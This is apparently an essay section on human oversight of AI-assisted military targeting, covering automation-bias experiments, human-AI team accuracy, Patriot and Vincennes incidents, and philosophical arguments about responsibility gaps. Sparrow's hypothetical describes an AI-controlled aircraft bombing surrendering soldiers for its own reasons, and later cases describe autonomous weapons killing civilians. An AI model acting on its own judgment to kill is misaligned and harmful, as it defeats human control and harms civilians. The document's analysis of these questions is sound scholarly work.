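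The amount of human review can also vary from one target to the next. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, more than analysts could check. They propose a controller that combines the software's confidence in each detection with the commander's tolerance for risk at the time. High-confidence detections would skip the analysts' queue, while low-confidence ones would wait for a person to check them. Only a person could give the final authorisation.

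Under this scheme, the officer who authorises a strike may be the first person to look at the target. The confidence scores may also be wrong when they matter most. Lowrance and his co-authors warn that software trained on exposed targets in summer is likely to misjudge half-hidden ones in winter, and nothing ensures that its confidence will drop when it does.

Like the loop labels, these levels do not show whether the person can decide well. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions of control that a NATO team developed: the person's freedom to choose, power to change what the system does, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Two crews working at level 5 could differ on all six.

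### A machine with only a veto

From level 5 up, the machine can carry out an attack. In the reverse arrangement, people start all attacks and the machine can only block them. The nearest existing example may be AFATDS, the US Army's artillery software. Lowrance and colleagues explain that it can check whether a fire mission breaks the boundaries that staff have drawn to protect their own troops, civilians, infrastructure and religious sites. Leaders usually also check with airspace managers, probably because they doubt that the software has the latest positions.

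Giving the machine only a veto avoids most of the moral objections to killing by machine, because the machine never selects anyone to kill. If it fails to detect a hospital, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the machine. If it blocks a lawful attack, the enemy escapes, and soldiers who needed the support may die. A veto is therefore better suited to planned strikes than to self-defence, where a mistaken block could lead to the loss of a ship. Letting the crew override the veto would reduce that danger, but would also turn the veto into a warning that they could dismiss in a hurry.

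The machine could also make people less careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws, describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An artillery officer who knows that the software blocks strikes on hospitals may stop looking for hospitals, including any that the software's map leaves out.

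### Tool or teammate

Armed forces increasingly speak of "human-machine teaming", and some critics object that a machine is a tool. The dispute is partly about what the machines do. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models take over some of the initiative and interpretation from people, unlike the target-recognition software and alerts that armed forces have used for decades. Davidovic considers this a danger to human judgement, perhaps one that nobody can remove. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) similarly describes agency, the ability to make choices and act, as distributed between people and machines.

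Morally, people can expect less from a machine than from human teammates, who owe each other loyalty, can explain themselves and share the blame when something goes wrong. Nobody can punish or shame a machine, so nobody bears the share of blame assigned to it. Soldiers' trust in each other also includes confidence in each other's goodwill, but they can base their trust in software only on its record of performance. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* found that people's trust in AI teammates drops quickly after failures and recovers slowly. It advises designers to avoid social cues that raise expectations.

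Calling a machine a "teammate" fairly describes how much it can influence a decision, but misleads people about who should answer for that decision. The word would do further harm if it made people defer more to the machine, which experiments can test.

### When a pair beats both its members

Suppose a person and a machine each label 100 vehicles as military or civilian. The person is right 80 percent of the time, the machine is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average the results would be:

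| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

The person and the machine disagree about 26 vehicles. If the person always knew whose answer to trust, the pair would get 98 right. If the person tossed a coin at each disagreement, the pair would get 85 right, fewer than the machine alone. For the pair to beat the machine alone, the person has to pick the correct answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69 percent.

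If the person is right only about vehicles that the machine also gets right, the pair can get at most 90 right. A pair therefore does better than either member alone only if they make different mistakes and the person is good enough at telling whose answer to trust.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

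Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
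| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks where people choose among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks where people create something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beats the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how armed forces usually describe decision support.

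The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since built *AutoAnalysis*, a version that updates itself and covers only generative AI. They report that pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed the comparison). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

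These findings weaken one common argument for human approval of targets. Once software recognises tanks better than analysts do, letting an analyst overrule it will on average make the labels less accurate. But recognising tanks is only a small part of deciding to strike, which also includes judging proportionality. The results support giving the machine the parts of the job it does better and leaving the rest to people, instead of having a person repeat the machine's work.

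### Identifying aircraft

People who decide with a machine's advice can make two opposite errors. They can rely on the advice too much, which is called automation bias, or they can reject it in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice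 was randomly correct or incorrect.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, hardly better than guessing, so many had little reason to stand by their first answer.

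In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI.

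Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they count as algorithm aversion. That figure probably greatly overstates aversion. The number of trials analysed is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

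The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but the study cannot show that West Point's training caused it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier. The cadets also got 77 percent correct during practice, against 52 percent for the civilians, and the statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference. The experiment did not test errors of omission, and nobody in it had to decide whether to shoot.

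### Advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's script described it as fallible.

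| | Laboratory study | Online study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. Holbrook's team chose a task in which memory was unreliable and participants never learned whether they had been right, so it can be reasonable to listen to a second opinion. But participants had no evidence that the robot's opinion was any good, and in the online study they rated the robots as more capable than themselves.

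The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The studies also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people defer more to machines than to other people.

In the online study, making the machine seem like a teammate slightly increased its already large influence. Participants changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

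*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and human advisers. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (4 million deaths). The assistant first advised minimising total deaths and later minimising civilian deaths.

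After the first advice, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and about half returned to their original answer. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference between the effects of robot and human advice. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers kept asking. Even so, it is worrying that future officers could be so easily swayed on how many civilians to sacrifice, whether the advice came from a robot or a human.

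### Officers who distrusted the machine

The largest study with military participants, however, found no evidence of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The gap was especially clear when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

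A comparison between two sources shows which one people trust more, but not whether they trust either too much. An officer might approve both kinds of recommendation without adequate checking. Rejecting more of the software's targets is an improvement only if those targets were bad. A reader of Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew researchers were watching, and pointed to press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza.

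The Israeli result and Holbrook's may both be right. Holbrook's participants had only a vague memory to compare with the robot's answer, while the Israeli personnel had a file to read and could decline to strike. People may well defer to a machine when they cannot check it and become suspicious when they know that a wrong approval will kill civilians. No experiment has yet varied both conditions with the same group of soldiers.

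### Planning software and language models

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH, in which companies' software works on the same problems as military staff. In the second trial, in 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that these solutions were about as accurate as people's. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that the software also made things up.

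The third trial, in September 2025, compared plans of action. The best program produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario used, and that the 97 percent figure is for the best of several programs. A tactically valid plan could still be unlawful. The figures compare people with machines and do not show how well an officer would choose among the machine's plans.

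Research on language models often leaves the person out. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, has models act as commanders in a simulated conflict and measures how often they choose civilian and dual-use targets. Such a test can help an army decide which model to reject, but it does not show whether officers would notice a bad recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model itself relies too heavily on another program's assurances. If models do this in targeting, an officer could receive a confident summary based on a sensor's mistake.

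### Air-defence crews

Air-defence crews have shared decisions with machines for decades, and some of those decisions have killed friendly aircrew. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

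Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe made errors, and the army's practice was to default to the automated settings. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 report on the Tornado found that the battery's crew were fully trained, but that their training had not focused on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

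The *Vincennes* is the opposite case. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the people on the airliner, so crews need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, doubt that present arrangements allow this. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four of them: the system aboard the *Vincennes*, the Patriot, and the systems that shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They found that as engineers automated more tasks, crews moved from active control to passive supervision, with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". A crew member may do nothing for hours and then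 have seconds to notice that the machine has made a mistake.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. They should also be able to call off an attack. The study examines only failures in detail, so it cannot show how often crews correct the machine in time. But it shows that a trained person at the console is not enough, and Bode and Watts fear that armed forces have come to accept the operator's reduced role as normal.

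### Remedies

A widely recommended remedy is for people to form their own view before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives. They cite a successful test of such measures, but its participants were planning healthy meals. In their own experiment, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke and still reversed it most of the time when the robot disagreed. Deciding first may help people who have good evidence of their own, but it seems to do little for those who are half guessing, and a ship's crew under missile attack has no time for it.

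Showing people how certain the machine is, or why it reached its answer, has had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that neither made a significant difference. Their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but cannot show that the explanations caused them. *Trusting the Tool* offers a reason for the mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than working it out oneself. So an outline drawn around a supposed gun barrel might help an analyst, while a paragraph about patterns in phone records might sound convincing but be hard to check.

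In the Israeli study, more detail made people as willing to approve the software's targets as those of human officers. That is an improvement only if the software's recommendations are good enough to approve. Reassuring labels can also create unwarranted trust. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). They call this good calibration, but they had made the advice correct or incorrect at random, so the adviser in this experiment was not as accurate as the label implied.

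A machine could instead ask for help when it is likely to be wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people worked with two image classifiers that were both 80 percent accurate, but one was better at judging its own ability. In the first round, people both over-relied and under-relied on that classifier less often. Each round had only eight participants, and they were labelling pictures, so the idea needs a much larger trial before anyone uses it for targeting.

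The evidence that training helps is suggestive but indirect. It comes mainly from the comparison between cadets and civilians, whose differences could have several explanations besides training. Horowitz and Kahn's results raise the possibility that a short course could do harm by giving people just enough knowledge to be overconfident. The content of the training probably matters too. According to a review that Kahn and her co-authors cite, people make more errors from automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Exercises in which the machine always works may therefore teach crews to stop checking it. Instructors could plant false targets and false alarms. The Tornado inquiry suggests the Patriot crew had seen too few of these. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but not sufficient.

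Workload limits have the least supporting evidence. The DASH programs produced a solution every 0.6 seconds, far faster than anyone could read. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot in combat whose accompanying drone rapidly lists targets, one of them a civilian aircraft with the wrong label, which the pilot could easily overlook in the rush. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers somewhat more often in harder rounds, but these rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

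A commander could cap the number of recommendations at what the staff can properly check. If each check takes 15 minutes, four analysts can handle 16 targets an hour, and the software would have to hold back the rest. Lowrance and his co-authors would object that targets waiting in the queue may move or open fire, so they would let some skip the check. To set the cap, an army would need to know how quickly checking gets worse as recommendations pile up. None of these experiments measured that over a full shift, although a trial with planted errors could measure it fairly cheaply.

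## Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

Careful checking can make wrongful strikes rarer, but some will still happen. If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can try the soldier. But if an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame, because no person chose the target and a machine cannot be guilty. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer, although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

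### Matthias on machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the problem for machines in general. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house during normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

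Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers by comparing new images with old ones. The rover drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimize average waiting times, but could not have predicted this delay.

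Programmers lose control of learning machines in several ways. They cannot read what a neural network has learned, only test how it behaves. If a machine learns by trial and error while in use, they have to permit some errors so that it can improve. The machine may also act where nobody is watching. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

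Societies already accept some harms that are nobody's fault. If a technician loses a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible, and everyone shares the cost through taxes or insurance. That may be good enough for a lost rover or a missed meeting, but it is much harder to accept for a killing.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

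Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an armed aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. The AI has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

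1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. For an autonomous weapon, the candidates are the programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because a weapon that learns and makes its own choices will do things that they could neither predict nor control.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
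5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. An army owes it to the people it kills to have somebody accept responsibility for their deaths, and their relatives are entitled to know why the deaths happened and who was responsible. Responsibility also matters in practice, because prosecutors cannot punish war crimes if they have nobody to charge. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, and he considers a weapon unacceptable only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for its victims. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

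He also accepts that negligent programmers are responsible. If they warn the army about a fault and the army uses the weapon anyway, responsibility passes to the army. But he argues that once a weapon makes its own choices, blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Commanders who fire artillery are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks the same rule may be fair for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He considers the weapons that existed in 2007 to be of this kind, so his argument concerns more advanced ones. He argues that if a weapon really chose its own targets, it would be unfair to punish an officer for its choice.

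Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages or locking it up would punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. A robot capable of such suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, and the army would lose its main reason for building it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle can choose whom to shoot, so the adults who give the orders do not fully control what happens. But the child does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, because they will be too independent for their users to be responsible and not developed enough to be responsible themselves.

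### Tool or moral agent

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If it is a moral agent, it is responsible for its own choices. It might also have rights, so switching it off could be a serious wrong. If it is not a moral agent, its software only carries out decisions that people made. It makes no moral difference whether an army runs its procedures on a computer or in an office full of clerks. The people who made the decisions are responsible if they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. Robillard's journal article, *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), accuses Sparrow of an "incoherent conception" of machines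 that make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

That accusation is too strong, because ten-year-olds make genuine decisions and are not fully responsible for them. But the comparison with children may not help Sparrow either. Simpson and Müller (2015) discuss two cases in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys murdered the British toddler James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. In central Africa, Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings these children committed.

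Kony intended unjust killings, but Simpson and Müller think he would be responsible even without that intention. Giving weapons to someone who isn't competent to use them is negligent, just like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. By the same reasoning, an army that sends out a machine it knows is not quite competent is responsible for the result. This is a convincing reply to Sparrow's claim that commanders escape responsibility, but it doesn't cover an army whose machine has passed every reasonable test, which is more like the parents in the Bulger case.

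A reader of Robillard's post commented that, even if somebody is always responsible for a death, it may be very hard in practice to establish who, because so many people contribute to the weapon's design, training and use.

### The commander's control over the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts Sparrow's assumption that responsibility requires control and argues that commanders have enough of it. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order for which two things are true:

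- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region, out of radio contact, and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because the same order in a similar situation might have led it to bomb something else, or nothing. But the commander does control whether the weapon is there, and so whether people in the region risk being attacked.

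Himmelreich thinks control over the risk of a death is enough to make someone responsible for it. A killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random does not control which captive dies but is plainly responsible. Because the killer, unlike most commanders, means to do harm, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the rescue is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The rescue commander may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision. Himmelreich calls such a person answerable, which can include a duty to apologise, and distinguishes this from being blameworthy. A military commander who launches an autonomous weapon is likewise answerable for the risk, and is also blameworthy if the decision was negligent or reckless.

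Those who believe there is a responsibility gap could argue instead that the commander lacked knowledge. Himmelreich replies that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong people, and that armies test weapons to find out how often this happens.

Himmelreich's account is a good answer to the claim that commanders are not responsible because they don't choose each target. Its drawback is that the commander is responsible for taking a risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing of this column. The soldiers' relatives want to know why these particular men died, and "I accepted that something like this might happen" is a poor answer. However, the families of people hit by stray shells get much the same answer, and Sparrow does not think artillery leaves nobody responsible. On other theories, the commander can be responsible for the bombing itself, either because responsibility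 can depend partly on luck or, as with the tracing condition, because the bombing resulted from an earlier choice.

### Acceptable error rates

If commanders answer for risks, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Simpson and Müller suggest doing this as engineers do for bridges, by setting a required standard of reliability, which they call a tolerance level. The driver is responsible if a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, and the builders are responsible if it falls because they put too much sand in the concrete. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere.

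A standard for an autonomous weapon might allow one civilian death for every 100 combatants killed. If everyone did their job and the weapon met the standard, nobody would be to blame for that one death. Somebody might still owe compensation, just as a drug company might owe it to a patient who suffers a rare side effect of a worthwhile medicine. So Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for some deaths, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use.

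It may seem unfair to impose this risk on civilians, who never agreed to it, in order to protect the attacking army's soldiers. To show when such an arrangement is fair, Simpson and Müller build on an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
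| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G also treats people unequally, but it makes everyone safer. Autonomous weapons could resemble G if the attacking soldiers faced no risk and the enemy's civilians faced less risk than before. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the danger be as low as technology allows.

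These conditions are stricter than they look. As with Arkin's claim, the weapon should be compared with soldiers who have its sensors and software. If those soldiers would do better, the army has not reduced the danger as far as it can. The comparison also assumes that the same war would happen with or without the weapon. Simpson and Müller take seriously the worry that governments with such weapons will go to war too readily. If they do, a more accurate weapon could still leave civilians in more danger.

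### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and that it would be unfair simply to assign the blame to a commander. They propose that a person of very high rank, such as a general or a president, accept responsibility voluntarily. Before the army uses the weapons, this person would sign a "blank check", accepting blame or praise for whatever the weapons do, even without any other causal connection to it. Ships' captains already accept responsibility for their officers on similar terms. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse the weapons, and they think the army should not use them if nobody is willing to sign.

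The arrangement would give a powerful person a strong reason to insist on testing. But although consent can make it fair to impose a burden on someone, it can't make them guilty. If a mother offered to serve her son's sentence for murder, a court would refuse, because she did not commit the murder. A president who signs recklessly does wrong by approving a dangerous weapon, but Himmelreich's account already covers that. A signature also doesn't show that the president understands the weapon.

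Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe accepting responsibility for autonomous weapons as a moral gambit. The people who design, develop or deploy such a weapon cannot know everything it will do. They go ahead hoping that the worst will never happen, and accept moral responsibility if it does. For Taddeo and Blanchard, a signature is not enough, because it must also be fair and justified to hold these people responsible, and they must accept the verdict as a judgement on their own moral character.

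The trouble with a blank check is that the person who signs it is gambling with other people's lives. If the bet goes badly, the signatory may lose a career or go to prison, but someone else dies. Willingness to take the blame therefore doesn't show that the bet was acceptable. That depends on how large the risk is and who bears it, which Simpson and Müller's conditions address.

### Whether a gap would matter

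*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) argues that even if autonomous systems do leave responsibility gaps, these need not be a problem. This challenges Sparrow's first premise. Sparrow's practical reason for that premise is only as strong as the prediction that wars will become crueller if nobody is responsible, and an army could try to prevent that by other means, such as withdrawing a weapon after a wrongful attack. His other reason, respect for the dead and their families, does not depend on such a prediction.

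John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious wrong, and delegating them to a machine may spare people the terrible burden of being responsible. For example, a commander with one air-defence battery and two towns under attack might be glad to let software choose which town to protect. But people in the unprotected town might reasonably want somebody to bear that burden. Armies also want their commanders to hesitate before they kill, so the argument is weaker for attacks than for rescue or defence.

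Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. This may be true of what the words mean, but Königs could avoid the word "gap" and still ask what is so bad about a harm for which nobody is responsible.

Others worry more that belief in a responsibility gap could give officers an excuse, even though the gap argument is meant to stop armies from using autonomous weapons. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will let these systems "become a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". Competition with China adds to the danger, because armed forces increasingly see speed as necessary for survival. Robillard made a related point in 2017, warning that talk of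 a gap lets designers and officers avoid blame when they should be asking what they did wrong.

### The desire to punish

In 2016 Danaher raised a different worry, which he called the retribution gap. As Himmelreich summarises it, people want to see a wrongdoer punished, but nobody is culpable. This claim is about what people will feel, so it could be true even if every philosophical objection to Sparrow succeeds. A commander may be fully answerable for taking a reasonable risk and explain it honestly to a bereaved family, and the family may still want someone imprisoned.

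Officials may find someone to punish anyway, most likely a junior operator who happened to be on duty. A blank check would at least direct the anger at a powerful volunteer who had agreed to take responsibility, and Champagne and Tonkens think that some fair retribution is better than none. But if the volunteer took every reasonable precaution, they would not deserve the punishment, even though it would satisfy the victim's family.

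### Three deaths

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap makes it possible to test the argument on particular cases. A gap exists when nobody is responsible for something a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would be responsible for it. Suppose an autonomous weapon patrols a farming district to attack armoured vehicles, and in each of three cases it kills a civilian.

In one hypothetical case, trials have shown that an autonomous weapon mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk, and the developers say so in the manual. The commander launches it at dusk anyway, and it kills a farmer on a tractor.

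In one hypothetical case, an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle for every 100 military ones. The army knows this and has established that its soldiers would make more such mistakes. Everyone follows the rules, but the weapon hits a civilian bus.

In one hypothetical case, an autonomous weapon recognises and spares marked ambulances in every test. It later attacks a paramedic whose ambulance has stopped beside a burnt-out truck, and investigators find that it treated vehicles beside wrecks as hostile.

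| Death | Who must answer for it | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | The commander | The commander |
| Bus driver | The commander and those who accepted the error rate | Nobody, if the rate was as low as the army could make it |
| Paramedic, if the weapon was still learning | Those who approved its use | The same people, if they could have avoided the risk |
| Paramedic, if the software was fixed and well tested | Arguably the commander | Nobody |

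Because the developers disclosed the fault, those who used the weapon are responsible for the farmer's death, and even Sparrow would agree. If the developers had hidden the fault, they would be to blame instead.

Nobody is to blame for the bus driver's death, but it is probably not a responsibility gap on Himmelreich's definition. A soldier who took proper care and honestly mistook a bus for a troop carrier would usually escape blame too. The commander still has to explain why the risk was worth taking. Matthias objects that a good statistical record does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible. The objection is fair if nobody knew the error rate, but here the army knew and accepted it. It is harder to find out whether the weapon met its standard. A single death cannot show whether the error rate was one in 100 or one in 20, so investigators would need records of all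 its strikes.

Responsibility in the paramedic's case depends on what people knew about the software. If the army let the weapon keep learning on patrol, nobody could have predicted this particular mistake, but everyone knew they couldn't predict what the weapon would learn, so sending it over a populated district was reckless. Matthias thinks society cannot do without machines that learn while in use. That may be true of elevators, but an army could stop a weapon's learning before each mission and test what it had learned.

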